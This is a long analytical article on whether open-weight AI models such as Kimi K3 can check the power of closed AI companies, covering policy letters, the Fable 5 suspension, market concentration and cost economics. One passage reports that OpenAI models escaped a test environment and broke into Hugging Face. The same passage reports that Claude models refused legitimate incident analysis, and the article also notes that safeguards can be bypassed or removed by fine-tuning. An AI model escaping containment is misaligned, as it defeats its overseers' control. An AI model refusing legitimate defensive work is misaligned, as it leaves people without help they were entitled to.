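# Open-weight AI competition as a check on concentrated power, and the risks of wider access

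## What is the strategy, and what dilemma does it create?

Open-weight competition is a proposed remedy for the concentration of power in artificial intelligence (AI). A few companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, control the strongest AI models and sell access to them. Each company sets the price, decides who may use its model and for what, and can withdraw access. Advocates want governments to foster open-weight models, which anyone can download, so that customers and countries have alternatives. Critics answer that open models may help authoritarian states against democracies, and that nobody can supervise or recall a capable model once people have downloaded it.

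### Weights, and three ways to release a model

A current AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, the developer's computers repeatedly adjust these numbers, using a huge body of text, to improve the model's outputs. The finished weights determine how the model turns a question into an answer. Running the model to get answers is called inference. Anyone who has the weights and enough compute (chips and the data centres that house them) can run the model without asking the developer.

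Anyone who has the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning is further training that alters how a finished model behaves, for instance to make it better at tax law or to stop it refusing dangerous requests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that this needs far less compute than the original training. Distillation transfers part of a stronger model's ability to another model without access to the stronger model's weights. A developer puts many questions to the stronger model and trains its own model on the answers.

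Claude Fable 5 is a closed model, meaning that Anthropic controls the weights and users reach it only through a service. The company can watch for misuse, refuse requests and switch the model off, and a government with authority over the company can order it to do so. In June 2026 the US government pulled Fable 5, as Constantin (2026) recalled a month later in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*.

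Kimi K3, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download the weights, run them and modify them. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the file size as 1.56 terabytes, so it fits on an ordinary external hard drive. However, in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI recommends running the model on 64 or more accelerators (specialised AI chips) working together. The licence also requires a business that sells access to models, and whose group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before it uses K3 commercially.

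The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, has a stricter standard for open-source AI. Developers must release the weights, the full training code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also let anyone use the result for any purpose without permission, a condition K3's licence fails. Olmo 3, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is the standard example of a model that meets this stricter standard. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the training data, the code and the checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intermediate stages. They estimate that training the larger version took about 56 days on 1,024 Nvidia chips, or $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone can download the trained model for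 free. But that version has 32 billion weights, nearly ninety times fewer than K3's 2.8 trillion.

People often call both kinds of release "open source." The weights are enough for a customer who just wants another supplier, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to check what went into a model or build the next one without waiting for the original developer. In an example from Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), outside researchers used Olmo 3's training data and checkpoints to show that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate a model's apparent progress, which they could not have done with the weights alone.

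### The argument of July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. The company said the model still trailed Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but outperformed the other models in its tests. The news stunned developers, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it rattled investors. For eleven days, though, K3 was effectively a closed model. Users could reach it only as a hosted service, at $3 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $15 per million of output, while Moonshot promised to release the weights by 27 July. The market was therefore reacting to a strong, cheaper rival and a promise of open weights, and a closed Chinese model of the same quality might have had much the same effect.

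In *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, Chow (2026) reported growing speculation that the Trump administration would restrict open models. On 24 July, a group of companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Microsoft coordinated the letter, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote his first post on X about it.

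The signatories begin with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose successors' code now supports most of the internet, and claim that the United States faces a similar choice with AI. They argue that open weights let a start-up or a university build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They expect competition among model developers and among cloud, chip and application firms, and they say that customers who hold the weights cannot become locked in to one provider. On safety, they argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few such models creates single points of failure. They want policymakers to widen access to compute for start-ups and researchers, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also ask lawmakers not to treat ordinary distillation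 as theft, though they accept that unlawful extraction from closed models is a legitimate concern.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3's weights. In a statement on Anthropic's site, he denied that the company had ever advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not target the people to worry about, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He asked instead for measures to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, crack down on industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

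The two texts overlap more than the quarrel around them suggested. Neither side wants a ban. Amodei accepts that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases", and this last qualification matters a good deal for the strategy. Both sides say distillation concerns call for targeted legal measures, although the signatories stress how ordinary the technique is and Amodei stresses its use by companies backed by an authoritarian state. Both also admit that nobody can recall weights after release.

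The signatories and Amodei disagree about what should follow from that admission. The signatories favour "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants evidence before release. The difference is modest for a closed model, which the company can withdraw after the first bad incident, but it is crucial for an open-weight model, because copies will already be in circulation by the time anyone has demonstrated a harm. The signatories say openness makes evaluation and red teaming (having people attack a model to find its weaknesses) easier, but they never make either a condition of release. Amodei's proposal also has a weakness. He concedes that testing would have to be global to work, which means China would have to take part, and he offers only a hope that shared fear of biological weapons might persuade it to join.

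### Who stood to gain

The letter had 25 signatories on the first day, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). Two days later it had 50, by then including Google and OpenAI, according to IT之家's *谷歌、AMD、Cloudflare等公司加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至50家* (2026). Willison counted 235 on 2 August, and a later copy of the letter on Microsoft's site lists roughly 270 names, but not Anthropic's.

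*25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, examines the signatories' motives. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models. Microsoft is OpenAI's largest shareholder, but it also rents out computing power and does not want to depend on one closed supplier. Meta has long given its Llama models away, which reduces what its closed rivals can charge. Venture capital firms back start-ups that could never afford to train a large model themselves. *Why Nvidia and Microsoft hate Anthropic*, by the newsletter writer nextword, adds that application companies such as ServiceNow and DoorDash would get a near-top model without paying for the research.

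Anthropic has as much at stake on the other side. It and OpenAI were preparing to list their shares at valuations close to $1 trillion, which depend on selling closed models at high prices. nextword observes that every business scared off K3 has one fewer alternative when it bargains with Anthropic. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused the company of using safety to defend its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Amodei acknowledged that a ban on open-weight models would shield American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal.

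These interests are real, but they were a poor predictor of which companies would sign the letter. On 24 July Constantin presented OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the closed-model leaders with most to gain from a crackdown, and 吕 read OpenAI's absence as an attempt to protect its commercial advantage. OpenAI and Google had signed by the end of that weekend. Observers then attributed Amazon's absence to its large stake in Anthropic, but Amazon signed within another week. The most likely explanation is that signing required very little of closed-model companies, since the letter commits nobody to release anything. For the same reason, even a list of 270 names is weak evidence that American industry will supply strong open models.

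### Containing companies and containing a technology

One meaning of "containment" in this debate comes from the Cold War, when the United States tried to limit the expansion of the Soviet Union. Applied to AI, it means limiting the power of a small group of companies. Chatham House, a London policy institute, calls the concentration of power a fundamental risk of AI that only wider access can mitigate. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski takes cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but similarly worries that a handful of private companies will end up deciding, in the name of safety, who can work at the frontier, the highest level of capability that any model has reached. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) rejects unconditional openness and calls for a research commons with enough money to compete.

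Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, popularized the other sense of "containment", in which the thing contained is a technology. *The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman and Bhaskar, defines it as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In some circumstances, that includes stopping a technology from spreading in the first place. Suleyman's model was civil aviation, which he credited to "an extremely strict licensing regime" in an Axios interview, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023). He later became head of the AI division at Microsoft, which went on to shepherd the July letter.

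A policy that limits the power of AI companies can undo efforts to contain the technology. Suppose a government pays for an open-weight model good enough to take customers from a closed leader. The leader can no longer dictate terms, because anyone can copy and alter the rival model, and nobody can cut users off from it. But the same properties mean that nobody can monitor who has the model or shut it down, and users can remove whatever safeguards the developer trained in. CSET traces both the benefits and the risks of open models to the fact that anyone can access, inspect and alter the weights. In the summer of 2026, one government could pull Fable 5. By contrast, seven providers were already offering K3 on the day Moonshot released its weights, and no order to Moonshot could have retrieved the copies.

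Restricting access to reduce risk can also concentrate power. Licensing modelled on aviation limits who may build AI, and the companies already in the lead are best able to afford a licence. Suleyman and Bhaskar acknowledge this conflict, describing a "narrow path" between openness and closure, with catastrophe possible on either side.

The severity of the conflict depends on the model. Releasing a weak model endangers nobody, and a very large one still needs a rack of chips that authorities could in principle track. But the strategy needs strong models, since weak ones give the leaders little reason to change their prices or terms. Some models may be good enough for most commercial work but not good enough to help with a serious attack. The signatories seem to have these in mind when they speak of matching the right model to the right job. If the range of such models is wide, governments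 can have much of the competition with little of the danger, but if it is narrow, they have to choose between competition and safety.

### A chain of three claims

The strategy depends on three claims, each of which can fail separately: public policy will produce strong open models, these models will give buyers and states a usable alternative, and the leading companies will then lose leverage over price, access and use.

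Some public money already supports open models. Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) reports a $152 million award from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia for fully open AI infrastructure, which began operating in May 2026. Nvidia plans to spend far more on open-weight models, $26 billion over five years, according to 吕. The model that caused the alarm in July came from China, without any help from American policy.

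Open-weight models already give some users an alternative when a closed company's rules block their work. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. When its staff investigated, the closed Claude models refused much of the work, because their safeguards treated analysing an attack like launching one. The staff got further with a version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) recounts. But few organisations can run a model the size of K3 themselves. Most will rent it from a hosting company, and the larger hosts need Moonshot's agreement.

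Most of the seven providers that offered K3 on release day charged exactly what Moonshot charged. One day of prices is limited evidence, but it shows that a model with freely available weights is not automatically cheap to use.

The danger of wide access begins once the first claim holds and strong weights are public, but the strategy produces its benefit only if all the claims hold. A government could fund an excellent open model and bear the risk, while the leading developers kept their customers anyway.

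### Two objections

One objection is that the strategy weakens democracies, because rival states can download the same weights as everyone else. CSET notes that this also weakens American controls on chip exports, since a country short of chips can fine-tune a finished model. It adds that customers who move to free models take revenue from the companies that fund the most expensive research, and the United States owes its lead to those companies. Amodei also fears authoritarian AI, but his worst case is a model more powerful than any American one, perhaps trained in secret and handed to the Chinese army. He calls it irrelevant whether such models have open weights. In his view, open releases mostly don't matter, and chips decide the outcome. The signatories argue the opposite, that restrictions would drive innovation overseas. They are right in one respect, because China already led in open-weight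 models, so American restraint would not have eliminated them.

The other objection is that nobody can supervise or recall a released model. A closed provider can cut off a customer it notices planning an attack, but no provider monitors someone running downloaded weights on their own machines. The signatories reply that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, and that defenders need models of comparable strength to find and fix weaknesses first. Amodei doubts that this holds in general. He argues that in biology a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while the defence takes years even when it goes well, as with the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. The signatories' example is computer security and his is disease, and both may be right about their own. A software company can send a repair to millions of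 machines in a day, but nobody can distribute a vaccine that quickly.

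## Where does the power of a few AI companies lie, and which parts can open models reach?

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Those companies buy many of their chips from Nvidia. A customer who pays for Claude or ChatGPT therefore supports a stack of powerful firms, and an open-weight rival threatens only some of them. The stack has five layers: chips, data centres and cloud services, capital and talent, frontier models, and distribution, meaning the products through which people use AI.

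### Chips

Open models have the least effect on AI chips, the layer where a single company is most dominant. The bank MUFG's market briefing *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026) puts Nvidia's share of the AI accelerator market above 80%. Peddie, in *AI processor sales are moving all the needles*, counts 108 companies that make AI processors and estimates that the largest one has 95% of the market. The estimates may differ because some counts leave out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own data centres.

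Publishing a model's weights does not help create a competitor to Nvidia. If more organisations run their own models, Nvidia probably sells more chips. Its very large customers are the ones with real bargaining power over it, since its top four or five buyers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Nvidia disclosures cited by Epoch AI.

Unlike customers of a closed model, users of open weights have some choice of hardware, because they can run the model on any chip with suitable software. Kimi K3 runs on chips from both Nvidia and its rival AMD. In *What Kimi K3 Costs to Run*, the cheapest suitable machine Dugan (2026) could find used AMD chips. This choice puts a little pressure on Nvidia's prices, but only as long as another company makes competitive chips.

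### Data centres and the cloud

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The leading model developers use a smaller share. OpenAI accounted for roughly 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and Epoch thinks the five best-resourced developers combined probably accounted for less than half. That leaves a lot of hardware on which companies and people other than frontier developers could run open models, though Epoch expects that the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years.

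Most organisations rent their computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google took 67% of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, according to Synergy Research Group data reported in CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*. New companies can still enter the market. CoreWeave, which specialises in renting out AI chips, grew from almost no revenue to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years and joined the ten largest cloud providers, according to TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*.

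The developer of a closed model decides which clouds may sell it, whereas a customer using an open-weight model can move it to another host and get the same behaviour. K3's licence weakens this benefit because hosts with revenue above $20 million need Moonshot's agreement to sell the model. The newsletter Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. The clause does not affect a company that runs K3 only for its own staff.

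Each of these hosts still needs a data centre, and the data centres are mostly in the United States. MUFG puts the American share of frontier AI compute at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's below 5%. Epoch AI, which counts leading AI chips by the nationality of their owner, puts Chinese companies' share at only a little over 5%. On either count, a European government that downloads a free model still faces the larger problem of getting the computing power to run it.

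### Capital and talent

Konwinski puts the all-in cost of training a new frontier model in the billions of dollars. Few organisations can raise that much. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) found in *2025*, an annual market report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, that nearly half of venture funding was going to a handful of frontier AI developers.

Nobody seems to publish a comparable figure for talent. Konwinski believes many of the most talented researchers now work in a few closed labs, but gives no count. There is better evidence that talent is scarce. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, a policy submission to the EU, reports fewer than 0.63 qualified candidates for each advanced AI engineer vacancy in Europe.

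Open weights give the recipient the product of all this money and skill for free. A university that could never train K3 can study and adapt it, but still depends on someone else to fund the next model. Ai2's Olmo 3 shows that a non-profit can build a useful model, though one much smaller than K3. An organisation that runs its own model also needs engineers to keep it working, and they are in short supply. Customers of a closed service leave most of that work to the provider.

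### Frontier models

Open weights compete most directly with the companies that sell access to models. Economists often measure concentration in such a market with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. To calculate it, take each company's market share in per cent, square it, and add up the squares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, while a market of a hundred equal companies scores 100. Squaring gives large companies extra weight. One company with 40% of the market adds 1,600 points, while forty companies with 1% each add 40 in total.

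Tully and colleagues estimated shares of American business spending on large language models in late 2025. The estimates cover spending on API (application programming interface) access, which lets a company's own software send requests to a model.

| Supplier | Share of spending | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 1,600 |
| OpenAI | 27% | 729 |
| Google | 21% | 441 |
| All others | 12% | up to 144 |
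| Index | | 2,770 to 2,914 |

The score is a range because it is unclear how the "others" divide their 12%. A single company holding all of it would add 144 points, while thousands of tiny ones would add almost nothing. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market scoring above 1,800 is highly concentrated, and this one is well above that. A market split equally among about three and a half companies would score 2,770.

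In mid-2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) gave Anthropic 32%, OpenAI 25%, Google 20%, Meta's Llama 9% and DeepSeek 1%, which yields a concentration index of roughly 2,130 to 2,300. Some or all of the apparent rise since then could come from a change in method, because the mid-2025 shares measured how much companies used each model and the later ones estimate how much they spent. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many different models, Anthropic handles only about 12% of the tokens but receives roughly half the money (Fortune, 2026). It would therefore add 144 points to an index of usage there and about 2,500 to an index of spending.

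The index also overstates the power of companies that release open-weight models. If Moonshot's K3 won 40% of the market through a dozen competing hosts, the index would treat Moonshot as a dominant supplier, just like Anthropic, even though Moonshot could neither switch the model off nor stop a customer from changing hosts. Market share is a reasonable guide to a company's power only when the company also controls the supply.

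### Where the 88% comes from

The three largest shares in the table add up to 88%, which advocates of open models cite as evidence of dangerous concentration. In September 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026) used the figure to support the claim that a handful of firms can set prices and dictate terms. Its author, Hrant Kostanyan, credits the figure to Menlo Ventures. Kostanyan works at Reflection, which develops open-weight models and signed the July letter.

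Menlo has an interest in the result because it is an investor in Anthropic, and a larger lead makes Anthropic more attractive to customers and future shareholders. Its report marks the investment with an asterisk and presents Anthropic's lead as one of its main findings. Menlo based the estimate on a November 2025 survey, conducted with an outside research firm, of 495 American decision-makers at companies already using AI tools. Respondents said what share of their AI work went to each model. Menlo weighted the answers by business size and checked them against published financial information where it could.

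The figure therefore covers only American businesses that buy models through an API, leaving out consumers and the rest of the world. It is also a year old. DSHR's Blog (2026), citing a news analysis, reports that closed American models have since been losing business customers to cheaper Chinese open-weight ones. The blog post is a weak source for the size of any shift, but a shift in that direction is plausible given how much the open models improved in 2026.

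A survey by another investor, the venture capital firm a16z, ranks the companies differently. It found that OpenAI took about 56% of what large businesses spent on AI models, more than twice Menlo's estimate. At that share, OpenAI alone would contribute 3,136 points to the index. The surveys differ on which company leads, but both show that a few companies dominate, and the argument for open models depends on that finding. The exact 88% figure is much less certain.

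Menlo's survey also found that open models had only 11% of the business market in late 2025, down from 19% a year earlier, and that Chinese open models had just 1%. Llama, the open model most widely used in large companies, had received no major new release since April. Businesses could have downloaded an open model at any time that year, but most chose to pay for something better. Even a strong open model competes only with what the leading companies sell, so those companies keep any advantage they gain from more capable models they have not released.

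### Distribution

Most businesses never choose a set of model weights. According to Tully and colleagues, companies bought 76% of their AI uses as finished products in 2025 and built the rest. They spent $19 billion on AI applications, compared with $12.5 billion on direct access to models. Of the $19 billion, $8.4 billion went to general-purpose applications, and 86% of that went to assistants, led by ChatGPT Enterprise, Claude for Work and Microsoft Copilot. In a panel of about 1,000 medium-sized and large companies, around 85% used OpenAI in some form and nearly 55% used Anthropic, according to data from the firm Yipit reported by a16z.

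CFG argues that the leading providers' advantage increasingly lies in what surrounds the weights, including reliable hosting, safety tools and help with legal compliance. Open models offer none of this by default. Customers also stay with the leading providers because a familiar product already installed on every employee's computer is hard to replace.

Open weights reach this layer mainly through other companies' products. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for features its customers use. The maker of the coding tool Cursor built its internal model on Qwen. Such companies can replace a closed supplier without their customers having to learn anything new. Newcomers can also enter the application layer more easily than the lower layers. Start-ups earned 63% of AI application revenue in 2025, up from 36% the year before. Tully and colleagues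 attribute part of Cursor's success against Microsoft's GitHub Copilot to its freedom to adopt the best model from any developer.

### Raising the price and cutting off the service

Companies that can set prices can often also refuse or withdraw service, but the two powers affect customers differently. If the price rises, a customer can pay it, complain, or gradually move elsewhere. A customer who loses access has to stop work until a replacement is running, and may not be able to get the original service back at any price.

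An open model can limit the prices AI companies charge even if few people use it, because a credible threat by customers to switch may be enough. It protects a customer whose provider cuts off access only if the customer has already tested the model and found somewhere to run it.

Fable 5's customers had almost no time to do either when the US government intervened in June 2026. At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Mythos 5 has powerful cybersecurity abilities, and Fable 5 is a version of it with added safeguards for general use. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone, so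 American customers lost access that night along with European ones.

*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was narrow and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same things. It objected that the bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, but it complied.

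Access came back unevenly. In late June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company reopened Fable 5 worldwide (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). In the meantime, EU officials had negotiated with the White House over access (The Next Web, 2026, *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*). The EU's cybersecurity agency was among those cut off. A contract with Anthropic could not have helped, because the decision was made by the US government, in which European customers have no vote.

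The two-and-a-half-week suspension probably did only modest practical damage. Anthropic's older models stayed available, and AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued during the suspension that other models were good enough for most European work, except for some cyberdefence. This suggests that an open alternative would have to be strongest in cyberdefence to matter, because the users who most needed the suspended models were defending computer networks.

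In an earlier dispute, the American government was the customer. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow its models to be used for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic refused, seeking exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. President Trump responded in February 2026 by ordering all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, Kahn reports. In March the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, which also barred defence contractors from using its models in government work. Anthropic is challenging that designation in court.

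Neither a government nor a developer can easily restrict how an open-weight model is used, because the developer no longer controls the copies. CFG cites allegations that Meta's open models were used in military applications that their licence prohibited. Losing Washington's lever over European customers, which some people welcome, also means losing Anthropic's lever against mass surveillance.

Milder conditions also matter. Anthropic requires Fable 5 users to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it can investigate attempts to defeat the safeguards, and it admits that the policy hurts it with customers. An organisation running a model on its own machines would decide for itself how long to keep its data.

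### Does power stay with the owners of compute?

In a 2024 article in *Nature*, David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued that "open" AI does little on its own to reduce the power of large technology companies. Building models and running them at scale still takes compute, data and skilled labour that a few companies control, even if people are free to download a model. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith, Patel and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, makes a similar case and adds that dominant firms can use selective openness to strengthen their position, for example by getting outside developers to adopt their tools and technical standards.

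K3 is a good test, because it is both very capable and very large. The memory needed to hold a model is the number of weights multiplied by the bits used to store each one, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights at 4 bits each:

2.8 trillion × 4 ÷ 8 = 1.4 trillion bytes, or 1.4 terabytes

Dugan estimates that working memory brings the total to about 1.5 terabytes for one user. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard AI chip, has 80 gigabytes, so holding that much would take 19 of them. The practical minimum is eight newer chips, such as Nvidia's B300 or AMD's MI350X, and a busy service needs several such machines. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) reports that the standard software on 16 of Nvidia's newest chips produced 118 tokens a second for a single user, or 370 with an added technique to speed up output.

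Dugan works for DigitalOcean, a cloud company that both rents out these machines and sells access to K3 by the token, so it earns money either way. It charges about $4.76 an hour for each AMD chip. Eight chips cost about $38 an hour, $27,800 a month, or $334,000 a year, whether or not anyone uses them. A hosting service would provide about 1.85 billion output tokens for $27,800 at the usual price of $15 per million.

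Whether renting a machine saves money depends on how many people share it. Dugan assumes that a heavy user uses 50 million tokens a month. If all of those were output, the hosted service would charge $750 per user, and renting the machine would break even at about 37 heavy users. Input costs only $3 per million tokens, so if half of the tokens were input, the bill would fall to $450 per user and the break-even point would rise to about 62 users. Neither calculation includes the salaries of the engineers who keep the machine running.

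These numbers only partly support the critique. It is impractical for an individual to run K3, and almost nobody could afford to train it. But a hospital group, a university or a medium-sized company could afford a third of a million dollars a year to run it, a tiny fraction of the billions that a frontier developer spends on training. A much wider range of organisations can now run a near-frontier model without its developer's permission.

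Changing the model is harder than running it. Dugan notes that the 4-bit format is meant for inference and that further training needs higher precision. At 16 bits per weight, K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes, or about 20 of the newer chips, before counting the extra memory that training requires. Some methods need less hardware because they train only a small add-on to the model, but a full fine-tune takes an organisation with a lot of hardware. Smaller models are much easier to handle. By the same formula, the 32 billion weights of the larger Olmo 3 take up 64 gigabytes at 16 bits and fit on a single H100. The critique is therefore strongest for the largest models, which are the most likely to worry a closed competitor.

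Widder, Whittaker and West are also right about where the money goes. Most users of K3 will pay a cloud company, and three companies collect two-thirds of cloud spending. Still, a cloud company has less power over a customer who rents a machine to run K3 than Anthropic has over a user of Fable 5, because the customer can copy the weights and move them to another cloud company. In June, Fable 5's users could not get the same model from another company.

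But a customer who rents computers needs another provider outside the reach of the same government. DigitalOcean offers the two kinds of chip that suit K3 only in Atlanta, Richmond and Kansas City. A European agency that rented one would be running a Chinese model that nobody can recall, but a US government order could still take away the machine it runs on.

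## How does a free model limit what a dominant company can do?

Open models limit how much a dominant company can charge and give its customers an alternative. They also let many hosts sell the same model and let customers own the versions they adapt.

### A ceiling on price

Suppose a buyer gains v dollars when a model completes a task and nothing when it fails. A closed model succeeds with probability q_c and costs p per attempt, so the buyer gains v·q_c − p on average. An open model succeeds with probability q_o and costs c to run, for an average gain of v·q_o − c. The buyer prefers the closed model only if

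v·q_c − p ≥ v·q_o − c

Rearranging the terms gives the highest price the closed seller can charge:

p ≤ c + v(q_c − q_o)

The most a closed model's seller can charge is the cost of running the open model plus the value of the closed model's extra reliability. Suppose a task is worth $20, the closed model succeeds 90% of the time, and the open model costs $1 to run. If the open model succeeds 80% of the time, the seller can charge at most $3. If the open model succeeds 40% of the time, the limit rises to $11. If the open model cannot do the task, the buyer's only alternative is to leave it undone, so the seller can charge up to $18, the expected value of using the closed model.

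The value of the task matters as much as the gap in reliability. With the same ten-point gap, the ceiling is $3 on a task worth $20 and $201 on a task worth $2,000. Costly mistakes raise the ceiling too. If every failure also does $50 of damage, the ten-point gap is worth $7 instead of $2 on the $20 task, and the ceiling rises to $8.

But the price ceiling drops sharply when a buyer can check the result cheaply and try again, as with code that has to pass a test. An open model that succeeds 40% of the time needs 2.5 attempts on average, so each success costs $2.50. The closed model needs about 1.1 attempts, so its seller can charge at most $2.25 per attempt, compared with $11 when the buyer has only one try. This assumes that failures are random, because retrying doesn't help with a task that the open model can never do.

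Open models should therefore do much to hold down prices for routine, low-value or easily checked work, and little for valuable work that they do badly. Much AI use seems to be of the first kind. In *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) studied purchases through OpenRouter and Microsoft's Azure cloud. On an index that combines several benchmarks, the best model available in December 2025 scored above 0.7, but 90% of the tokens on OpenRouter went to models scoring about 0.6 or less. Translation needed the least capable models and programming the most capable. But token counts are a poor guide to spending, and Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that the leading companies will move into long, specialised tasks in fields such as law and healthcare, where a small gap in reliability is worth a lot.

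### Having somewhere else to go

A customer who wants to leave a closed seller has to rewrite prompts, retest products and perhaps retrain staff, which raises the price the seller can charge. If switching costs $100,000 and the customer expects to run 100,000 tasks, the seller can charge an extra dollar per task before the customer gains by leaving. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter reduce switching costs by offering hundreds of models through one interface.

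In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month grew from about 25% in mid-2023 to 50% in mid-2025. Most of the firms using several models still sent over 90% of their work to one of them, which Demirer and colleagues interpret as experimentation. Even so, a firm that has tested a second model can threaten to leave more credibly than one that has not.

Customers can also switch to a rival's closed model, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at different times in 2025. But that rival can later raise its price or refuse to serve them.

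### Many sellers of the same model

In 2025, only OpenAI and Microsoft sold GPT-5 on OpenRouter, while 16 hosts sold DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) uses this example to explain why open models cost so much less. That summer, users paid an average of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. Extra sellers do not lower the price of a closed model in the same way, because its developer controls the terms. For example, five services offered Claude Sonnet 4, all at the same price.

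Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models with similar benchmark scores and found that open models were 87% to 90% cheaper, depending on the calculation. They counted 90 hosting companies by December 2025, up from 27 a year earlier. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) reports 131 a year later.

Competition among hosts is weaker than these numbers suggest. In late 2025, 14 open models had ten or more hosts, but 137 had only one. Prices for identical weights also varied widely, partly because some hosts run them faster. When a host cut its price by 1%, its usage rose by only slightly more than 1% in the short run. The increase would have been much larger if buyers saw hosts as interchangeable.

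The strongest open models have also become relatively expensive. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the best open model in September 2026 at 60% of the closed leader's price. In the formula, c is the buyer's price for the open model, including any profit for the host and developer. If hosts charge $3 instead of $1 in the example above, the closed seller's ceiling rises from $3 to $5. A restrictive licence like Kimi K3's can therefore help Anthropic keep its prices up as well.

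### Keeping a fine-tuned model

A company that fine-tunes an open model keeps the new weights and can move them to another host. If it fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service, it usually cannot take the result elsewhere and may lose it when the developer retires the original model. Fine-tuning an open model can also raise q_o on the company's own tasks, which lowers the most it would pay for a closed model, even if the open model remains worse in general.

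People who run open models on their own machines care a lot about control. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134 discussions on r/LocalLLaMA, an online forum for these users, and found that members valued privacy, the ability to adapt a model, and protection from sudden changes to a commercial service. But even these enthusiasts complained of difficult software and weaker performance.

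An adapted model also loses value as newer ones appear. None of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed ten months earlier. The owner of a fine-tuned model must either repeat the work on a newer model or fall behind.

### Savings that buyers leave unclaimed

Nagle and Yue estimated how much buyers could have saved by switching to open models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models on OpenRouter that had an open alternative with a higher benchmark score and a lower price. They then calculated what users of those closed models would have paid if they had all switched. They repeated the analysis with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing the replacement.

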